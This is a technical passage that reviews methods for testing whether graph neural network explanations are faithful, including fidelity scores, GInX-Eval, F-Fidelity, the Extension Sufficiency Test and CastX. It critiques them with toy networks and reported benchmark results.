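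In a broader test, Zheng and colleagues made explanations of known quality by deleting edges from the true motif and adding others. They correlated each score with the number of edits. The ideal correlation is −1 for the Fid+ scores and 1 for the Fid− scores. For a GCN on the mutagenicity data, the ordinary Fid+ and Fid− scores had correlations of −0.19 and −0.28, while the robust versions had correlations of −1.00 and 1.00.

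For a GIN on trees with attached grids, both kinds of score ranked the explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the order implied by the annotation. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this GIN generalizes poorly, but it classified 97% of the test nodes correctly. The GIN may instead not rely on the grid edges in the way the annotation assumes, in which case the mismatch may not be an error in the scores.

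Small deletions can miss redundancy. Suppose the explanation consists of $a$ and $b$ in the capped and threshold networks, where deleting both removes the whole output. With random deletion, the capped network loses its output only if both neighbours disappear, which happens in 1% of selections, so the explanation scores 0.01. The threshold network loses its output if either neighbour disappears, so the explanation scores 0.19. An explanation made of several interchangeable parts will therefore get a low score, while irrelevant edges in an explanation are barely penalised, as with ordinary fidelity.

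### Training the network on damaged graphs

GInX-Eval, a procedure by Amara and colleagues, trains the network on graphs with missing edges before testing it on them. It deletes the 10% of edges that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats these steps with 20%, 30% and so on. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted edges contained information that the network could not recover from the rest of the graph.

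Amara and colleagues found that deleting 90% of the edges in the mutagenicity data, starting with the annotated ones, lowered accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. They also found that gradient methods were mostly no better than a random ranking. This is weaker evidence against those methods than it seems, because on all but one dataset, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the annotated explanation. They attribute this to correlations between edges, which mean that losing even a few informative edges can hurt accuracy badly.

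The more serious problem with GInX-Eval is that fine-tuning changes the weights, so it no longer tests the network that made the prediction. Suppose every house motif in the data is attached to a tree and every cycle motif to a grid, and the original network uses only the motifs. An explainer that highlights the motifs is then faithful to that network. But once GInX-Eval removes them, the fine-tuned network can learn to use the trees and grids instead. Accuracy stays high, and the explainer appears to have highlighted nothing important. The test measures how much information about the label remains in the damaged graphs, whether or not the original network used it.

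The deletions can even add information. If an explainer removes different shapes from graphs of different classes, the network can learn to infer the class from what is missing. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this in *F-Fidelity* by fine-tuning a copy of the network once, on inputs with up to 10% of their elements deleted at random rather than by an explainer. The test then removes a random part of each explanation, never more than 10% of the whole input. For an explanation containing 40 of a graph's 100 edges, the default setting would delete half, or 20 edges, but the limit reduces this to 10.

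The main experiments used images, time series and text, not graphs. Deleting 10% of the pixels lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 42%, but the fine-tuned copy stayed at 73%. To compare evaluation methods, the researchers added increasing noise to an explanation and checked whether its score got steadily worse. Ideally, the correlation between noise and score would be −1. For one explainer on these images, it was 0.81 with ordinary fidelity and 0.99 with retraining for each explainer, both in the wrong direction, and −0.60 with F-Fidelity.

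F-Fidelity still tests a fine-tuned copy rather than the original network, though the copy is usually a more similar one. On one time-series dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy on intact inputs from 82.2% to 86.4%, so the copy must classify at least 4% of them differently. Fine-tuning with larger deletions makes the copy more robust but reduces its agreement with the original. Even a copy that agrees with the original on every intact input could reach its predictions in a different way.

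### Realistic graphs while the explainer is learning

Di Mauro and colleagues observe that these evaluation methods leave the explanation fixed, although many explainers also alter the graph while searching for one. When GNNExplainer weakens edges, for example, strange model outputs on the altered graph can influence which edges the explainer selects.

*Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this earlier stage. It keeps the candidate explanation, uses a variational graph auto-encoder to perturb the rest of the graph, and joins the two into a "proxy graph". Training alternates between several updates of the generator and one update of the explainer. As with DSE, the network under study remains unchanged, but the result depends on what the generator has learned as normal surroundings. The explainer also adapts to this generator, so the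 generator's errors can end up in the explanation.

The methods differ in which network they run and how much extra work they need:

| Method | Network it runs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| DSE | The original | Training a generator, then many runs per explanation (50 in the film review example) |
| Robust Fidelity | The original | 50 runs per score; 302 seconds instead of 57 for a GCN on the mutagenicity data |
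| GInX-Eval | A new version for every explainer and deletion level | About 10 fine-tunings per explainer, each repeated with 5 random seeds; 24 to 291 seconds per fine-tuning |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuned copy | One fine-tuning, then 50 runs per score |
| Proxy graphs | The original | Training a generator alongside the explainer |

GInX-Eval takes almost an hour per explainer for a GIN on the mutagenicity data, where one fine-tuning takes 67 seconds. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other metrics, not for routine use.

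As a quick check of whether any of this is necessary, the F-Fidelity study suggests deleting 5% or 10% of the input at random and measuring how far accuracy falls. One of its text classifiers lost less than 3 percentage points at 10%, and ordinary fidelity ranked the explanations for that classifier almost perfectly. On graphs, a similarly small drop would support tests that delete a few edges. It would provide little support for tests that keep only the explanation, since a house motif left on its own has lost the entire tree it was attached to.

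## Tests of whether an attribution reflects causal influence

Many papers test an explanation against a predetermined answer, such as a planted motif or the group of atoms that chemists hold responsible for a molecule's property. An explainer scores well if it ranks the edges in that answer above the rest. Other tests alter the graph, rerun the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies, so they don't need a predetermined answer.

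### When the network uses something else

Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected that a network may not use the part of the graph that the annotation marks. One reason, recounted in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), is that networks have bias terms, which are constants added to their sums. A network trained to tell graphs with houses from graphs with cycles can learn to detect only cycles and let its bias terms produce "house" when it finds none. Deleting a house then doesn't change the prediction, yet an explainer that highlights the house gets a perfect score.

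A network that does use the motif may use only part of it. For example, a house is a square with a triangle on top, while a five-node cycle contains no triangle. If the rest of the graph contains no triangles either, the network can tell the two motifs apart by detecting triangles alone. An explainer that correctly highlights only the triangle then gets a lower score for leaving out the square.

An explainer can also match the annotation without examining the network. Faber and colleagues warned that listing a target's nearest neighbours may be enough to do this. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* that on some existing benchmarks, picking a node or edge at random can recover the annotated answer. They wrote a graph generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid these problems, and found that leading explainers failed on graphs with large annotated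 explanations.

High accuracy doesn't remove the objection, because a network might recognize a pathway of several nodes from just one or two of them. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four explainers on planted patterns such as hubs and pathways. The networks classified every test graph correctly, and the paper concludes that all differences in the results reflect the explainers. Perfect accuracy shows that the networks learned the task, but not which nodes they used. The objection is much weaker when the network's rule is known, as with the hand-set weights of Matuszek and colleagues.

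### Fidelity scores

Fidelity scores need no annotation. Let $G$ be the input graph, $R$ the explanation subgraph, $C$ its complement and $p$ the probability of the class that the network predicts for $G$. The two basic scores are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = |p(G) - p(C)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = |p(G) - p(R)|.$$

A necessary explanation should have a high Fid+, and a sufficient explanation should have a low Fid−. Some versions count changes in the predicted class instead of measuring probabilities, much like the loyalty curves of Llorente and colleagues.

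Papers don't use these names consistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) calls Fid+ "sufficiency", while the formulas in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) attach the plus sign to the score computed by keeping the explanation. The inconsistency can change the characterization score, a harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. With the definitions above and equal weights, an explanation with a Fid+ of 0.9 and a Fid− of 0.1 scores 0.9, but swapping the two definitions lowers its score to 0.1.

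In the capped toy network, $y = \min(a+b+c,\,1)$ with inputs 1, 1 and 0, the pair of $a$ and $b$ gets a perfect Fid+ of 1 and Fid− of 0. The whole neighbourhood gets the same scores, even though it includes the irrelevant $c$. Tai and colleagues cite a bias towards redundant explanations, along with distribution shift, as reasons to rely mainly on human annotations. Annotations avoid these problems, but they measure plausibility rather than causal influence.

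### A common template

Azzolin and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual scores follow one template, which combines a measure $d$ of how far the output moves with a probability distribution over the changes the test allows.

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big].$$

Altered graphs drawn from $p_R$ contain the whole explanation, and those drawn from $p_C$ contain the whole complement. On this raw scale, a good explanation has a low Suf and a high Nec.

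| Score | Property | How it measures change | Changes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Sufficiency | Probability of the predicted class | Delete the whole complement |
| Robust Fid− | Sufficiency | Probability of the predicted class | Delete random edges of the complement |
| Unfaithfulness | Sufficiency | Kullback–Leibler divergence over all classes | Set features outside the explanation to zero |
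| Fid+ | Necessity | Probability of the predicted class | Delete the whole explanation |
| Robust Fid+ | Necessity | Probability of the predicted class | Delete random edges of the explanation |

Message suppression doesn't fit this template because it leaves the input graph unchanged. Choosing between suppression and deletion is therefore a third choice, in addition to the two in the template, and it can change how well a ranking scores.

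Changing any one ingredient of the test can reverse its result. The threshold network, $y = \max(a+b+c-1,\,0)$, needs both $a$ and $b$. If the explanation is $a$ alone and the test deletes only $c$, the output does not change and the explanation appears perfectly sufficient. If the test deletes $b$, the output falls from 1 to 0. Azzolin and colleagues prove more generally that, for suitable networks and graphs, changing the distribution can move the score of the same explanation across the entire range of $d$.

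The choice of how to measure change matters when there are more than two classes. Suppose an alteration changes the class probabilities from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A score based only on the first class is zero because that class's probability hasn't changed, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distributions, is infinite.

To see whether this affects rankings in practice, they scored the explanations of three networks that select their own subgraphs (GSAT, LECI and CIGA). One test deleted random edges from the complement. The other could also replace the complement with one from another graph. On graphs like those in training, LECI came first with replacement (81 against GSAT's 78 on a rescaled measure where higher is better), while GSAT came first with deletion alone (84 against 82). On unfamiliar graphs, CIGA and LECI swapped the top two places between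 the two tests.

These reversals are small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached 9 points for a single score, so the proof is more convincing here than the experiment. The experiment also compares explanations of different networks. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* warns that scores based on a network's raw outputs are unreliable in such comparisons, because decision boundaries and output scales differ. Amara and colleagues' comparison of hard and soft removal is stronger evidence that rankings of explainers depend on the test.

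One safeguard is to compare each explanation with a random one of the same size. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) did this for gradient scores on node-classification tasks. Only a few of the graph-learning methods it tested consistently produced scores that did better than random edges.

### Irrelevant edges and deletion budgets

The second result of the 2025 paper concerns irrelevant edges in an explanation. In the chain $u_1 \leftarrow u_2 \leftarrow u_3 \leftarrow \dots$, only the edge from $u_2$ can affect a one-layer network's prediction for $u_1$. Suppose cutting this edge lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.6. One explanation contains only this edge, and another adds nine edges from further up the chain.

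| Explanation | Fid+ | Robust Fid+, deleting each edge with probability 0.1 | Deleting exactly one random edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge from $u_2$ | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| That edge and nine irrelevant ones | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Fid+ deletes the decisive edge whether or not the explanation is padded with irrelevant edges. Robust Fid+ deletes it with the same probability however many other edges the explanation contains, so neither score distinguishes the good explanation from the padded one. Deleting a fixed number of the explanation's edges does distinguish them, because each irrelevant edge makes the decisive one less likely to be deleted.

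The number of edges the test deletes has to be proportional to the size of the explanation. If the test deletes a tenth of the explanation's edges, it removes one out of 10 or two out of 20, and the probability of removing the decisive edge is 1/10 either way. If the number is instead a tenth of the edges in the input graph, the score depends on edges that have nothing to do with the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues give the example of an explanation with two edges, only one of which matters. If the graph has 10 edges, the test deletes one edge of the explanation, and the chance of deleting the relevant one is 1/2. If the graph has 20 edges, the test deletes both, so the chance is 1.

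The input graph is a confounder here because it influences which explanation the explainer selects and also affects the score by setting the number of deletions. The proposed correction is to use the same number of deletions for every graph, based on the average graph size in the dataset.

They tried this on GSAT's explanations for a benchmark in which the label depends on whether a graph contains a house, a cycle or a crane. When the explanations were enlarged from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, robust Fid+ improved slightly, from 18 to 21, while the corrected score fell from 54 to 34. Computing the corrected score meant deleting about 30% of an average graph's edges both times, which is nearly all of the smaller explanation but only a third of the larger one. The fall therefore indicates that the added edges mattered less than the original ones, though not that they were all irrelevant.

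A low corrected score can also come from redundancy. In the capped network, deleting only one edge from the pair of $a$ and $b$ never changes the output, so the pair scores 0 with a budget of one, but it scores 1 with a budget of two.

### Perfect faithfulness can be uninformative

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some networks, optimizing an explainer for the best possible faithfulness scores leads to useless explanations. Their theorem concerns strictly faithful explanations, which are both strictly necessary and strictly sufficient.

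The theorem assumes two classes and an injective network, which gives different outputs for inputs that differ anywhere within the target's reach. It also assumes that changes can remove or alter parts of the graph but not add any, and that the measure of change detects any shift in the probabilities, not just a different predicted class. If the target is a node and the $L$ layers only combine information from neighbours, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within $L$ steps of the target. If the target is a graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph.

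If an explanation of an injective network's output leaves out part of the graph within the network's reach, altering that part changes the output, so the explanation isn't sufficient. If it includes a part out of reach, altering that part has no effect, so the explanation isn't strictly necessary. The explanation that meets both conditions is therefore the same for every injective network with the same number of layers, whatever its weights, and can be found without running the network.

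This result depends on counting every change equally, so the explanation must include a neighbour that shifts the probability by one part in a million as well as one that shifts it by a half. Azzolin and colleagues note that explainers can avoid this by being slightly unfaithful, which allows a much smaller subgraph.

Networks that aren't injective can behave differently. If we allow only deletions, the threshold network has a strictly faithful and informative explanation, consisting of $a$ and $b$, but the capped network has no strictly faithful explanation. Any explanation that includes $a$ or $b$ fails strict necessity, because deleting one of them alone changes nothing, and any explanation that includes neither fails sufficiency.

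### Explanations known to be wrong

Researchers have usually validated faithfulness scores by checking whether they get worse as noise is added to an explanation, or whether they agree with annotations. Tan and colleagues, for example, justified their measures of necessity and sufficiency by showing that these measures correlated with how well explanations matched annotated motifs on three datasets. If the objection of Faber and colleagues is right, this is weak evidence, because the annotations may not describe how the network works.

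In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues built explanations they knew to be wrong. They trained self-explaining networks of three designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN) to predict the correct label while highlighting nodes chosen in advance for being uninformative. In the red-and-blue graphs, where the majority colour determines the label, these were the green and violet nodes. They were background pixels in digit images, hydrogen or carbon atoms in molecules, and a comma or a full stop in sentences. As the anchor-set theorem suggests, which of these nodes the network highlights can carry the label from one part of the network to the other.

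After this training, the highlighted nodes matched the chosen ones with an F1 score above 92% in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy never fell by more than 2 percentage points compared with normal training.

They then applied the existing tests to these explanations, with up to 50 alterations per graph. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if at least one alteration of the complement changes the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. A necessity test rejects it if at least one alteration of the explanation leaves the prediction the same. Every explanation was wrong by design, so the ideal rejection rate is 100%. The table gives the range over the three network designs, in per cent:

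| Test | Red and blue nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Fid+ | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Robust Fid− | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Replacing the complement | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

Fid+ rejected almost none of the false explanations for molecules, and robust Fid− missed most of the false explanations for sentences. Robust Fid− deletes only edges, so it can't detect when a network relies on the nodes themselves, for example by counting their colours.

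A more serious problem for necessity tests is that the classifier in these networks uses the green or violet node, so removing that node changes the output. The node is a mediator between the colour counts and the prediction. Suppose the network selects the green node. Removing it leaves the classifier without a clear prediction, so Fid+ scores it as necessary. When only the green node remains, the network selects it again and makes the same prediction, so Fid− scores it as sufficient. The explanation passes both tests even though it omits the colour counts that determined the prediction.

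### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table is the test that Azzolin and colleagues propose. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) considers every graph that lies between the explanation and the full input, and reports the largest change in output:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big).$$

There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the algorithm samples them. It keeps the explanation, deletes each other node with probability 1/2, then each remaining edge outside the explanation with the same probability, and runs the network on the result. It repeats this for a set number of samples and takes the maximum. Other scores take an average, which can hide a large effect from one alteration when most others have little effect.

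The rejection rate of about 48% on red and blue nodes seems to come from the sampling rather than the definition. If a network follows the colour rule exactly and the input contains any blue node, some subgraph that contains the green node has more blue nodes than red, but random sampling may not find it. For example, if a graph has 60 red and 20 blue nodes, deleting about half of each leaves around 30 and 10, and 50 attempts will almost never leave more blue than red. Consistent with this, more samples raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65%, while other tests levelled off at around 17% or below.

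They also applied EST to their normally trained networks. Nobody planted anything in these networks, so the correct rejection rates are unknown. The table leaves out two combinations that classified poorly.

| Dataset | Network | EST | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 59% | 12% | 6% |
| | DIR | 70% | 28% | 30% |
| | SMGNN | 87% | 54% | 78% |
| Digits | GSAT | 2% | 1% | 5% |
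| | SMGNN | 100% | 69% | 96% |
| Molecules | GSAT | 65% | 51% | 37% |
| | SMGNN | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| Sentences | GSAT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | DIR | 50% | 38% | 14% |
| | SMGNN | 4% | 2% | 4% |

On the digits and sentences, EST rejected few explanations that highlighted relevant nodes and many that highlighted background pixels or punctuation.

GSAT's rate of 0% on sentences has a different cause. Its explanation was the whole graph, so EST had nothing left to delete. EST measures only sufficiency and cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation.

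EST can also reject faithful explanations, because deleting half of a graph can produce something unlike the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation than to reject a faithful one. To estimate how often it happens, they trained networks to highlight everything relevant, such as all the blue nodes in a graph where blue is more common. EST rejected 1% of these explanations on the colour task and between 1% and 7% on the digits.

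Replacing the complement did much worse on this control, with rejection rates from 35% to 93%, which makes its 99% on digits and molecules in the earlier table less impressive. However, replacement tests a different claim from deletion, and some of these rejections are correct for that claim. Three blue nodes guarantee a blue majority if the test can only delete red nodes, but not if it can add ten red nodes from another graph.

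No such control exists for molecules, because nobody knows everything that is relevant in a molecule. Half a molecule is also an unusual input for the network, so the rejection rates of 94–97% for planted explanations and 65% and 75% for natural ones could include many false alarms.

The same study also shows that an explanation can match the annotation and still omit features the network relies on. Azzolin and colleagues added coloured patches to the digit images, with a different colour for each digit, and trained networks to highlight only the digit. The explanations matched the annotation with an F1 score of 99%. But when they swapped the colours, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. Blacking out the digit also reduced accuracy to about 9%, so the networks needed both the digit and the patches. EST rejected just over half of these explanations, while robust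 Fid− rejected none for SMGNN and 16% for GSAT.

### Averaging an edge's effect over similar graphs

All these tests evaluate an explanation on one graph. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *CastX* that an edge's effect in a single graph is unreliable and that an explainer should average it over many similar graphs.

CastX makes these graphs by randomly adding and removing edges in the original, while preserving properties such as connectivity and the distribution of degrees. It then deletes the edge $e$ from each variant $G_i$ and averages the effects:

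$$\bar A(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\hat y \mid G_i)\,\ln\frac{p(\hat y \mid G_i \setminus e)}{p(\hat y \mid G_i)}.$$

A trained agent uses such averages to remove edges one at a time, starting with those that seem to matter least. A permutation test then checks each edge by pooling the network's scores for the variants with and without it, shuffling them, splitting them into two halves and recording the difference between their means. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the one between the unshuffled groups. If the p-value is 0.1 or more, CastX removes the edge from the explanation.

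Yu and colleagues' main example is a carbon–carbon bond in a molecule that the network classifies as mutagenic. The bond has an effect of 0.35 in this molecule, but its average effect over the variants is 0.03, with a p-value of 0.5. They conclude that the bond is a spurious correlate and that the 0.35 figure is misleading.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same graph, so 0.35 is the actual effect of deleting the bond from this molecule, not a noisy estimate that more data could correct. An average of 0.03 means the effect is smaller, absent or reversed in the variants. Likewise, in the threshold network, deleting $a$ removes the whole output when $b$ is present and has no effect when $b$ is absent.

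The average effect of deleting an edge can be zero even if deleting it always changes the output. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of the edges $a$ and $b$ is present, and 0 otherwise. Deleting $a$ raises the output by 1 when $b$ is present and lowers it by 1 when $b$ is absent. If $b$ is present in half of the graph variants, the average effect of deleting $a$ is zero.

Yu and colleagues offer two arguments for the average. In the first, they split each prediction into a part that reflects patterns shared by all the graphs and a part that reflects individual variation, and assume that deleting the edge leaves the shared part unchanged. The average effect then shrinks towards zero, but only because the assumption already excludes the edge from the shared pattern. In the second, they prove correctly that the average varies less than a single effect, but this doesn't make an average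 over similar molecules a better measure of the edge's effect in a particular molecule.

The average is still useful because, if a bond's effect disappears whenever an unrelated edge changes, the effect may come from a quirk of the network near this particular input. The average is better for describing how the network treats a class of molecules, but an explanation of one prediction could report both.

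The p-value can test whether the average effect over all the variants CastX could generate differs from zero. For the variants it did generate, the average is exactly computable and is 0.03, so the only randomness is in which variants CastX generated. The p-value doesn't show whether the bond affects the prediction for the original molecule. A p-value of 0.5 also wouldn't be evidence that the average is zero, since the test may have used too few variants to detect a small effect.

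The test also discards useful information by pooling the scores. Suppose five variants have scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, and deleting an edge lowers each of them by 0.05. Of the 252 ways to split the ten scores into two halves, 210 give a difference in means of at least 0.05. The p-value is therefore 0.83, and CastX would remove the edge even though deleting it lowered the score in every variant. A test that keeps each variant's two scores paired, and only shuffles which one counts as "with the edge", gives a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06, so the edge would stay.

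The threshold of 0.1 is also a choice. In one molecule, CastX stopped removing edges when it reached an oxygen–nitrogen bond with a p-value of 0.076. This bond would also have failed the test at the common threshold of 0.05.

In benchmarks, CastX preserved slightly more predictions than a version of itself that used individual effects. Averaged over explanation sizes, the shares preserved were 0.95 and 0.93 for mutagenicity, 0.55 and 0.52 for Reddit graphs, and 0.92 and 0.90 for scene graphs. These figures measure sufficiency, so they support using the average effect to find subgraphs that preserve a prediction, but they don't show that it gives the right effect for an individual edge.

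### What each test can refute

A failed test can refute a specific claim about an explanation, which is often more than a passed test can establish.

| Test | Result | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one edge | The output changes | The output for this graph doesn't depend on the edge |
| Fid+ | The output stays the same | The prediction needs something in the explanation |
| Fid− | The prediction changes | The explanation is enough by itself |
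| Deleting a fixed number of edges | The output rarely changes | Each highlighted edge is needed individually |
| EST | One altered graph changes the prediction | Nothing outside the explanation matters while the explanation is intact |
| Averaging over variants | The average is close to zero | The edge has a similar effect throughout this group of graphs |
| Comparison with annotations | The match is poor | The explanation is what people expect |

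When a test reruns the network on an altered version of the original graph, its refutation of a claim holds even if the altered graph is out of distribution, because the claim is about what the network outputs after a stated change. Comparing an attribution with annotations refutes a claim about the network only when there is independent evidence that the network uses the annotated part.

Some tests catch failures that others miss. The green node passes Fid+ and Fid−, but EST can catch it. GSAT's whole-sentence explanations automatically pass both EST and Fid−, but a test that deletes a fixed number of edges would probably penalize them, since most edges in a sentence have little effect on the prediction.
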